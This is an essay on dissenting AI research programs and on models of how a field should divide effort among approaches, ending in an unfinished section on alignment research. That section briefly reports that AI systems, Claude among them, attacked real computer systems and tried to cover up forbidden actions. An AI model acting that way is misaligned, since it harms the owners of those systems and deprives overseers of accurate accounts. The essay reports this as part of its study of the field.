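Rosenblatt, Hinton and Brooks are famous partly because their programs later succeeded, at least in some respects. Few people write the history of a program that AI researchers rejected in 1975 and that still does not work. Because of this selection bias, the well-known cases can't show how dissent usually ends.

### How many rejected programs are sound?

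Suppose a field has 100 minority programs, and 5 of them are sound, meaning they would succeed with fair support. The leaders oppose 4 of the 5 sound programs and 90 of the 95 unsound ones, so only 4 of the 94 programs they oppose, about 4 percent, are sound. Their record will still look damning to a historian who later studies only the 5 successes, because the leaders opposed 80 percent of those.

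The 5 is an assumption, so the next table varies it. The leaders still oppose 80 percent of sound programs and about 95 percent of unsound ones.

| Sound programs in 100 | Sound and opposed | Unsound and opposed | Share of opposed programs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 93.8 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 90 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 8 | 85.3 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 75.8 | 17.4% |
| 50 | 40 | 47.4 | 45.8% |

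The historian's 80 percent is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row a real field is in. The last column depends almost entirely on the first and is always a little lower, because these leaders oppose unsound programs slightly more often than sound ones. Their approval is more informative than their opposition. In the original example, one of the six programs they accepted was sound, so an accepted program was about four times as likely to be sound as an opposed one.

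Even if leaders were actively hostile to good ideas, their opposition would be only weak evidence that a program was sound. If they opposed all 5 sound programs and only 60 of the 95 unsound ones, 5 of the 65 opposed programs would be sound, or 8 percent, compared with 5 percent of all programs. To judge a program more accurately, an outsider needs evidence about the program itself.

Nobody knows the success rate of dissenting programs in AI, because nobody kept a list of every minority program of 1970. Even a low rate wouldn't settle whether to fund dissenters. A funder who backed all 94 opposed programs would pay for about 23 programs per success, which could be worthwhile if one success is valuable enough.

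### Papers that wake up late

Citation records roughly show how often scientists recognize work late. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if scientists ignore it for years and then cite it heavily.

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed 450,000 papers from 1980. They looked for papers that were hardly cited for five years and then received at least 50 citations, or ten times the journal's norm, over the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 in 10,000.

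That figure counts every paper in the denominator, including those that succeeded at once. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) gives a more useful one for medicine. It covers papers that averaged no more than one citation a year for five years. Of these, 5,247 "woke up", averaging at least five citations a year over the next five years, and about 4.3 million did not, a rate of roughly one in a thousand. Among papers published between 1998 and 2002, 1,568 woke after five years and only 194 after ten.

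Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) object in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* that such counts depend on arbitrary thresholds. Their measure draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, it divides the paper's shortfall from the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then adds up the results. A paper whose citations rise by two a year for ten years scores 0. A paper with no citations in its publication year or the nine years after, then 20 in the next, scores 90.

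They applied this to 22 million papers and found a continuous range of scores, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They concluded that late recognition is "not exceptional". But most papers had low scores, so long sleeps followed by great success could still be rare. One of their examples is a 1955 paper by Eugene Garfield, coauthor of *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, which slept for almost 50 years.

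Few of the most extreme cases of delayed recognition look like suppression. The top fifteen include papers by Albert Einstein, Irving Langmuir and Karl Pearson, none of whom lacked standing. Recognition usually came from researchers in other fields. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80 percent of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) adds that some physics papers had to wait for better experimental techniques. Social causes may matter too, and *Delayed Recognition* lists several that researchers have proposed, including an author's low rank and institutional conservatism.

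These rates are probably too low for serious rivals to a dominant program, because most ignored papers are minor. A citation count would also miss a case like neural networks in 2000, because the people who still believed in them were citing one another. Still, the studies show that most ignored work stays ignored, and that its chances of recognition fall with time.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He had earlier built a program that started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered prime numbers, and then stopped producing interesting results. He concluded that a machine needs a very large amount of everyday knowledge before it can learn much by itself. Once Cyc had enough, it was supposed to read ordinary text and keep learning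 without its builders.

Lenat (1995) gave examples of what Cyc's builders entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias don't print such facts. Cyc stored them in a formal logic that can express distinctions that English leaves implicit. For example, "every Swede has a king" means that they all have the same king, while "every Swede has a mother" does not mean that they share one. An inference engine combined the statements and could list each step behind an answer.

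Even simple rules needed exceptions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that the rule "everyone has an older mother" can't always hold, or there would already have been infinitely many people. They also describe a trade-off, which they say Cyc overcame, between a logic rich enough to capture English but slow to reason with and a fast logic that leaves too much out.

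Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. By 2017 it had taken about 2,000 person-years and had nearly a hundred times the estimated number of rules. It cost about $200 million. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that it was ready. Its customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. But Cyc never reached the stage at which it would read and learn on its own.

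Cyc had a fair trial, and a longer one than almost any other AI program. A consortium of American computer companies paid for its first decade, and military and commercial customers supported it after that. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests this may have been because the system was closed. If so, Lenat's own choice to keep it closed was the main obstacle to outside testing. Cyc never competed on the public benchmarks where neural networks were winning people over.

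### Hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins founded Palm, which made a popular pocket computer in the 1990s, and then turned to brain research. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that the whole neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, runs one procedure, remembering sequences of patterns and predicting what comes next. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to build software on this principle, an approach he called hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). He expected it to lead to truly intelligent machines.

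Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) arranges its cells in columns, and only about 2 percent of the columns are active at a time. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but each represents it in a different context. The note C, for example, activates the same columns whether it follows A or B, but different cells within them. The previous note primes certain cells, which then fire first when C arrives and inhibit the others in their columns. If no cell in a column was primed, they all fire, which signals that the input was unexpected. HTM learns by strengthening the connections that predicted correctly, without backpropagation.

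HTM was good at spotting odd readings in streams of data, such as the load on a computer server, and it did well on a benchmark Numenta had designed for that task. It never became competitive at recognizing photographs or processing language. Numenta later used its ideas about sparse activity to speed up ordinary neural networks, and in 2024 it started a new project based on Hawkins's more recent theory of the brain.

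Hawkins did not depend on hostile reviewers, because he had private money, a bestselling book and his own staff. Numenta published its code in 2013, so anyone could try it. He could reasonably answer that a few dozen people at one company could not compete with the thousands improving deep networks. But deep learning also had few supporters in 2005, yet it won the ImageNet contest seven years later.

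### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, made a more radical claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that no computer program could ever match human mathematical understanding.

1. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply and that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement G, which in effect says "F cannot prove G". F can't prove it, so G is true.
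2. Suppose that human mathematicians are computers, and that F captures everything they can prove.
3. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So they can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts step 2.

Most logicians reject the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can normally prove that conditional statement too. Mathematicians would know something F can't prove only if they knew that F was consistent. But F would be a description of their own reasoning, perhaps billions of symbols long, and they have no way to check it. They have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms before Russell found a contradiction in those axioms.

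Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so his argument should apply to what they could establish in principle. That makes it an argument about ideal mathematicians, and its implications for brains are no longer clear.

He also needed a physical process that no computer could imitate. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, proposed quantum effects in tiny protein tubes inside neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff disputed the calculation, but few neuroscientists have adopted the theory.

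Penrose's argument got a very good hearing. His books sold widely, journals printed long exchanges between him and his critics, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for unrelated work on black holes. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts heavily against the view that mathematical discovery needs an insight that computers lack. It doesn't directly refute Penrose's argument, because a computer can prove any single theorem from suitable axioms.

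All three of these programs were tried and still failed, and Lenat and Hawkins were as confident and persistent as Hinton. If both successful and unsuccessful researchers have those qualities, a funder can't use them to predict who will succeed.

### Scaling, a minority view that won quickly

The belief that larger neural networks would become generally capable was itself a minority view around 2018. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described the strong version, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can get more sophisticated behavior simply by training ever larger networks on more data. Most researchers expected progress to need new ideas. According to Gwern, DeepMind thought it would have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and Google Brain was too focused on practical products to bet on scaling.

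OpenAI made it. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary so that it could take investors' money, and in 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor. Its researchers had found that a model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as training uses more computation. One version of the formula, for C units of computation, is

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 10 percent. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives an error of 1.73, and a thousand times as much computation would reduce it to 1.24.

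The formula does not predict what a model with an error of 1.24 can do. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen at that size. So the skeptics of 2018 were not ignoring decisive evidence, since the believers had a trend in their favor and a guess about what abilities would follow.

They won unusually fast. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that many organizations would change course because of GPT-3. By May 2022 several had built models of the same kind, and Gwern was mocking people who now found it "boringly obvious" that bigger models do better. The hypothesis's central claim has held up very well, though its simplest version has needed some additions, since later models' abilities also come in large part from human feedback, trial-and-error training and the use of tools.

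This was opposition without much suppression. OpenAI did not need a grant panel to approve its experiment, because investors could pay for it in the hope of a profit. But such investors also funded Numenta, so their support is not a reliable test of which dissenters are right. Gwern's essay also shows selection bias. He honors the "fanatics" who foresaw the triumph of deep learning and shames their critics, but he has no matching list of fanatics from the same years who bet on trends that then stopped.

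### LeCun's world models

Language models are now the mainstream, and LeCun is one of their best-known critics. He still believes in neural networks but thinks predicting text is the wrong way to train them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by his estimate, has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He thinks machines will need a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen next in the physical world and what their own actions would change.

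Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, E, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and does the same for the hidden part, y. A second network, P, tries to predict the summary of y from the summary of x. Training reduces

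‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. E can leave the leaves out of its summary if they are unpredictable. It could also cheat by giving every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, the trainers compute the summary of y with a second copy of E that changes only slowly.

In June 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta reported that a model of this type, trained on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from its training data. The result was promising but modest compared with those from robots whose controllers were developed from networks trained on text and pictures.

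His predictions about language models have fared worse. In early 2022 he said that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year ChatGPT could explain this. He has also argued that errors must accumulate. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent for 1,000 words and almost zero for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but today's models write very long chains of reasoning and correct many of their own errors along the way.

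LeCun would be vindicated if a robot trained mainly on video could do housework in unfamiliar homes after far less practice than its rivals, and robots built on language models stopped improving. If companies instead just add a world model to a language model, he will have been right that language models lacked something important but wrong that they were a dead end.

### Sutton's case for experience

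In a 2025 interview, Sutton called language models a dead end, even though they improve with more computing power, like the methods he favored in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write, so they have no goal to achieve in the world and get no feedback on whether they were right. They also stop learning once people start using them. He predicts that systems that learn continually from their own actions will overtake them, and that language models will then become another example of AI researchers relying too much on human knowledge.

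The evidence so far supports half of this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a language model purely by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 16 percent to 71 percent. Most leading models now receive this kind of training, which uses methods Sutton helped invent. But they all begin with human text, which seems to have been a very good starting point. As of December 2026, AI agents can do many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, although using them does not normally change their weights.

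To vindicate Sutton's strong claim, someone would have to build an agent that becomes generally capable without first imitating people. A weaker vindication, which is closer, would take a model that keeps learning on the job and comes to outperform models that don't.

### Marcus and the hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs both neural networks and symbols, an effort he describes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* as the work of a whole career. He and Lenat predicted that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with formal reasoning. They gave examples of what ChatGPT got wrong without formal reasoning. It invented a journal article when a doctor asked for a source. It also said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

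Current models rarely make mistakes as silly as the one about Romeo, and they improved mostly through more training, without anything like Cyc. So the two were wrong to treat such failures of common sense as a sign of what networks can't learn. Their worry about trust is still justified, because models still make things up.

Hybrids have also had successes. In mathematics, a language model can write a proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. If Lean rejects a step, the model gets the error message and tries again, so a wrong guess uses some computing time but does not end up in the finished proof. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, rewarding it for attempts that Lean accepted. In 2024 AlphaProof and a second hybrid, for geometry, together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medal. Several of the most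 important AI proofs of 2026 also came with computer-checked versions. Language models write and run code for much the same reason, since a network may make mistakes in tasks that a program does correctly, such as adding up a million numbers.

Marcus counts models that run code as a vindication of hybrid AI, and he has a point. Proof checkers and programming languages are fully symbolic systems, and some descend directly from the logical tradition in AI. Networks are more reliable when they can use them.

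It is harder to say how much of the ability comes from the symbolic part. In 2025, a year after the hybrids won silver at the Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with 35 points out of 42, writing their proofs in ordinary English with no proof checker and no code. The checker seems to matter more for verifying a proof than for finding it. The symbolic part also differs from what Lenat had in mind, because Lean contains no hand-written common-sense facts, such as that people must be awake to eat.

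A fair test would give the same questions to a hybrid whose knowledge people can inspect and to a plain network of the same cost. These would be ordinary questions whose answers no program can check, such as requests for medical advice. If the hybrid made far fewer serious mistakes, and larger networks did not close the gap, Marcus would be right for the reasons he gave.

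## How much diversity of approach a field should keep

A field has to decide how many of its researchers should work on approaches that most of them consider inferior, even if it can't tell which of those approaches will succeed. Since about 1990, philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of that decision.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a research community can be badly run even when each researcher behaves sensibly. In his imagined example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models, and they all agree that X-rays give any one of them the better chance. So they all use X-rays and never find the structure, because only model building would have worked.

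Suppose ten researchers have two approaches to choose from, A and B, and at most one can succeed. If n people work on an approach, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. Each additional person halves the gap between an approach's probability of success and its upper limit, which is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. Since both can't succeed, the field's chance of solving the problem is the sum of the two probabilities.

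| People on A | People on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.599 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.699 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.150 | 0.748 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.595 | 0.175 | 0.770 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.591 | 0.188 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.194 | 0.775 |

The tenth person on A raises its chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same person would add ten points by starting work on B. The best split is six and four, which gives about 0.78, while putting everyone on A gives about 0.60.

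But a researcher who wants to work on the approach that succeeds will choose A, whatever the others do, because A has a 0.30 chance with only one person on it and B's chance never exceeds 0.20, however many people join. When all ten reason this way, the field's chance of success falls by 18 percentage points, even though no one has made a mistake.

Kitcher used the same kind of curve and derived the best split for any two approaches. If N people are available and the ceilings are p₁ and p₂, the number who should work on the first approach is

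n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

where k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. In the example k is ln 2, or about 0.69, and n comes to 5.8.

Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and a community can benefit if some members pursue ideas that they and their colleagues think are probably wrong. It can also benefit from stubborn members. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence of the time was against them.

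### What a prize can do

Kitcher suggests that selfish researchers may divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. With all ten researchers on A, each has a chance of about 0.06. Someone who moves to B alone has a chance of 0.10, so one of them moves. A second person also gains by moving, because two people on B have a chance of 0.075 each, while nine on A have less than 0.067 each. A third would lose by moving, so the researchers settle with eight on A and two on B. This gives the field a 0.75 chance of a solution and recovers most of what it had lost.

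This works because even one person working on B can accomplish something. Kitcher also considered approaches that achieve little until enough people have joined. Let x be the number of people on an approach divided by the number it needs to reach its ceiling. The approach's chance of success is its ceiling times 3x² − 2x³, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as people join.

In a field of 100 people with the same ceilings as before, where each approach needs 30 people, putting seventy on A and thirty on B would give the field a 0.80 chance of success. But if everyone is already on A, each person has a 0.6 percent chance at the prize, and someone who left for B alone would have less than 0.07 percent. At least thirteen people would have to leave together for the move to improve their individual chances. Kitcher concludes that a field may be more flexible if laboratory heads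 can take their staff with them when they switch approaches. Rosen's group at SRI switched together in the 1960s, though it moved toward the majority approach.

Science already has a prize of roughly this kind. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others who were close get little or nothing. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) explains the rule as a way to distribute people among research programs so that society benefits most. A second discovery of the same thing adds little, so it makes sense to reward only the first. In the worked example, if both approaches can succeed and their chances are independent, six people on A and four on B have a 0.67 chance of at least one success, down from 0.78, because B sometimes solves a problem that A has solved too. Splitting the field then gains only seven percentage points.

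The rule has drawbacks that these models leave out. Romero (2017) points out that the argument for the rule assumes published findings are sound, yet it discourages researchers from repeating one another's experiments to check. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of large molecules such as proteins. The most promising projects attracted the most competitors, and researchers finished them faster but less well.

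How well a prize draws researchers to a neglected approach also depends on what they believe about their chances. If the ten researchers thought B's ceiling was 0.1 when it was really 0.2, anyone considering being the first to leave A would expect a 0.05 chance at the prize and would stay. The priority rule therefore doesn't help when a field has wrongly dismissed an approach, which is when the field most needs help. The prize may also come too late. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for neural networks in 2024, 53 years after Rosenblatt died.

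### How a community gives up too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's chances of success from the start, but real researchers learn them mostly by working on the approach. Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a bandit problem, after the slang for a slot machine, because a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it.

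Suppose doctors have an old treatment that they all know works 50 percent of the time. A new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent.

1. Each doctor has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Doctors above one half use the new treatment, and the rest use the old one.
2. Each treats 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
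3. Each tells the result to certain colleagues, who are the doctor's neighbors in a network.
4. Everyone revises their belief by Bayes's rule, which shifts it toward whichever possibility made the observed results more likely. Then the next round begins.

Results from the old treatment provide no information about the new one. So if every doctor's belief falls below one half, they all stop using the new treatment, get no more evidence about it, and never return to it.

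Zollman shows how easily this can happen with four researchers who initially give the new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better. The last two test it. The treatment is better, but each of them gets a result with probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds in the treatment's favor by two thirds. After all four have heard both results, even the most confident researcher is down to 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

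If the most confident researcher had not heard about the other's bad luck, the confident researcher's belief would have fallen only to 0.56. That researcher would have run another trial, giving the community another chance to find out the truth.

Research on stomach ulcers is a real case of this kind. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer looked at tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, so most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

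In Zollman's simulations, communities that shared less information found the better option more often. If ten doctors stand in a ring and each hears only from the two on either side, they settle on the better treatment about 97 percent of the time. If everyone hears from everyone, they do so about 89 percent of the time, because one run of bad luck can discourage them all from using it at once. A ring in which everyone also hears from one central doctor does worse than the plain ring and better than the fully connected group. This seems to be due more to the added connections than to the central doctor's influence, because when Zollman tested every possible network of up to six people, the total number of connections mattered much more than how unequally they were distributed. However, sparse networks took much longer to agree.

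Stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication. If the most confident of the four researchers had started with a belief of 0.80, hearing both bad results would have lowered it only to 0.64, and the trials would have continued. In a later version of the model, Zollman found that fully connected groups did very well if their members began with strong opinions. But groups with both strong opinions and few connections did badly, because many of them were still divided after 10,000 rounds.

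Zollman therefore concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to test them before it converges on one. If the spread ends too soon, people abandon an approach because of a few unlucky results. If it never ends, they keep funding work on the worse option after they have enough evidence to drop it, and patients keep receiving the worse treatment.

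### Only when the problem is hard

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values and found that the advantage of sparse networks mostly disappears. Zollman had made the new treatment better by only a tenth of a percentage point. When it was one point better and there were ten doctors, the ring network beat the fully connected one by less than 2 percent. At 2.5 points or more there was no difference, because both networks almost always got the right answer.

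The structure also mattered less in larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original tiny difference, the ring always succeeded and the fully connected group succeeded 99.12 percent of the time. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, and few people would accept that delay for less than one extra percentage point of reliability.

Restricting communication helps only when a community is small, collects little data, and is choosing between options of nearly equal quality. Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would prefer that researchers keep testing both options, or that the field set a rule for how much evidence it needs before rejecting one, because everyone could then still use all the results. They accept that transient diversity helps, which held in all the models they discussed.

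Later work has mostly accepted that transient diversity is useful and argued about how to produce it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that habits, garbled messages and sparse networks all help groups by slowing the spread of a single solution. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* examines whether diversity is the decisive factor. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, an overview of the field, Zollman (2025) reports that diversity helps with difficult problems but brings little benefit with easy ones. He adds that people who explore an unpopular option bear the burden themselves while everybody shares the benefit, so a community of individuals left alone will probably explore too little. Several laboratory studies also offer some support for the value of diversity, since groups of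 volunteers searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members could see less of what the others had found.

### Explorers and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models research as a search across an unknown landscape, with many more options than a bandit problem. Each location is a possible approach, and its height is how much researchers would learn from it.

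Suppose a one-dimensional landscape has seven approaches in a row, with values of 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9. A researcher who starts at the left and moves only to better neighbors will stop at 5, and so will anyone who follows the same path. To reach 9, somebody has to pass through 4 and 2, which look like steps backward.

Weisberg and Muldoon simulated "followers", researchers who prefer approaches that others have already found good, and "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have already tried. Mavericks did far better than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers made the followers more productive too.

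J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed both results in 2015. They showed that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best way to search, and they traced the supposed advantage of a mixed population to errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's work. They then extended the model to more complicated landscapes, where they found reason to doubt that learning from others helps much.

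Their criticism undermines the best-known argument for mavericks, but other landscape models still find some benefit from diversity. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen 2017) found that diversity helps only if the problem is hard enough. In the row of seven, for example, if the values were 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, anyone who walked uphill would reach the top and a maverick would add nothing. In *Better than Best*, researchers who switched to any approach better than their own, chosen at random, could outperform researchers who always switched to the best one known. Researchers who always switch to the best crowd onto a single hill too quickly. Unlike mavericks, those who choose at random among better approaches never have to choose something that looks worse.

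### The perceptron, and how many people are enough

The perceptron's decline partly fits these models. Widrow and Rosen each had good reasons to leave, but afterward almost nobody was left to train layered networks or produce new evidence about them. Several of the models' assumptions fail, however. Kitcher's researchers move freely between approaches, while American AI researchers needed money that came mostly from one agency. The treatments in Zollman's model have fixed success rates, but neural networks became more promising with each generation of computers, so a failure in 1965 was poor evidence of how they would perform in 1985. Zollman's doctors understand their results correctly, whereas many AI researchers took theorems about one layer of weights as evidence against networks with several. Symbolic programs and neural networks could also both succeed at some tasks, which makes dividing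 the field less valuable than in the example where only one can.

Even if every assumption held, a funder would need numbers that nobody has. In the next table, there are still ten researchers and A's ceiling is still 0.6, but B's ceiling and how much each newcomer contributes vary.

| B's ceiling | Share of the remaining gap each newcomer closes | Best split (A and B) | Chance with best split | Chance with everyone on A |
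|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 6 and 4 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 7 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 7 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10 and 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The best number of people on B hardly changes when B's ceiling falls to a tenth, although the benefit of having them there almost disappears. The best number drops from four to zero if each newcomer closes a tenth of the gap instead of half, because A can then still make good use of a tenth researcher. For neural networks, nobody in 1970 could have estimated either the ceiling or the share of the gap each newcomer would close to within a factor of ten.

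The stakes matter too. Kitcher worked out a second case in which a field must choose between two theories and wasted effort does harm. If everyone works on one theory, the field gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the field divides, it has a probability p of settling the question correctly, for a smaller gain u₂, and otherwise gains nothing. Provided that each theory gets enough people, dividing is better when

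p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true. Suppose p is 0.8 and u₂ is half of u₁. The field should divide if the evidence favors one theory by 55 to 45, but not if it favors it by 80 to 20.

The models therefore support keeping some people on minority approaches, at least once the leading approach has more people than it can use well, but they don't support a particular percentage. They also conflict on how to spread the minority's share. On the first of Kitcher's curves, a researcher contributes the most when working alone on an approach, so a funder should scatter single researchers over many unlikely ideas. The same money would do more good on the second curve if it paid for one group of thirty, because a lone researcher there achieves almost nothing.

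## Mainstream and heterodox agendas in alignment research

For most of AI's history alignment was a minority concern, and some of the people who dismissed it had been dissenters themselves. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. Few AI researchers took up his warning over the next fifty years. In 2014 Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI arriving in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, who then led research at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Etzioni, who had built the softbots, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter said never and about two thirds said in more than 25 years. He published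 the results as evidence that experts saw no threat, though he had asked only about timing.

Opinion then changed quickly. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the share of machine learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. That year Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Britain set up a government institute for AI safety, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which has since made 60 grants and raised its total funding to £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and CIFAR, which once kept Hinton's group together.

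The early alignment researchers were right that capable systems would do harmful things their developers did not intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. But the field's best-known claim is much stronger. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Ng's joke about Mars is not evidence for that claim, because he could have been wrong to dismiss the subject and Yudkowsky and Soares could still be wrong about the outcome.

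### Money, people and publications

Mainstream alignment research in late 2026 studies the language models that companies already sell. Researchers train these models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, monitor what they do, and try to understand what happens inside them (interpretability). Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, divides the team's work into "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight". At a July 2026 meeting of nearly 200 people in Seoul, the talks kept returning to measurement and standards, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

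About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical questions. These numbers depend heavily on who is included. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts more than 500 people on company teams that adjust models after their main training. Most of them can't be among the 600, because that would leave almost nobody for other technical safety work. It is unclear whether they should be included, since teaching a chatbot to follow instructions is partly alignment research and partly product development.

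The same review links to about 800 papers, posts and other pages. It lists 183 outputs under evaluations and about 200 under interpretability. It lists far fewer for four of the less favored agendas described below, with 10 for agent foundations, 10 for natural abstractions, 6 for brain-like AGI safety and 2 for Scientist AI. The review's companion website, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, sorts agendas by the problem they address, with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 under corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

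The counts are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. AE Studio commented that the titles of all three outputs listed for its work, and a critique of that work, were invented, probably by a language model that had helped with the review. These errors came from carelessness rather than hostility, but they hurt a small program more because fewer readers know enough to notice them.

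Charitable funding is easier to trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these estimates for the largest funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
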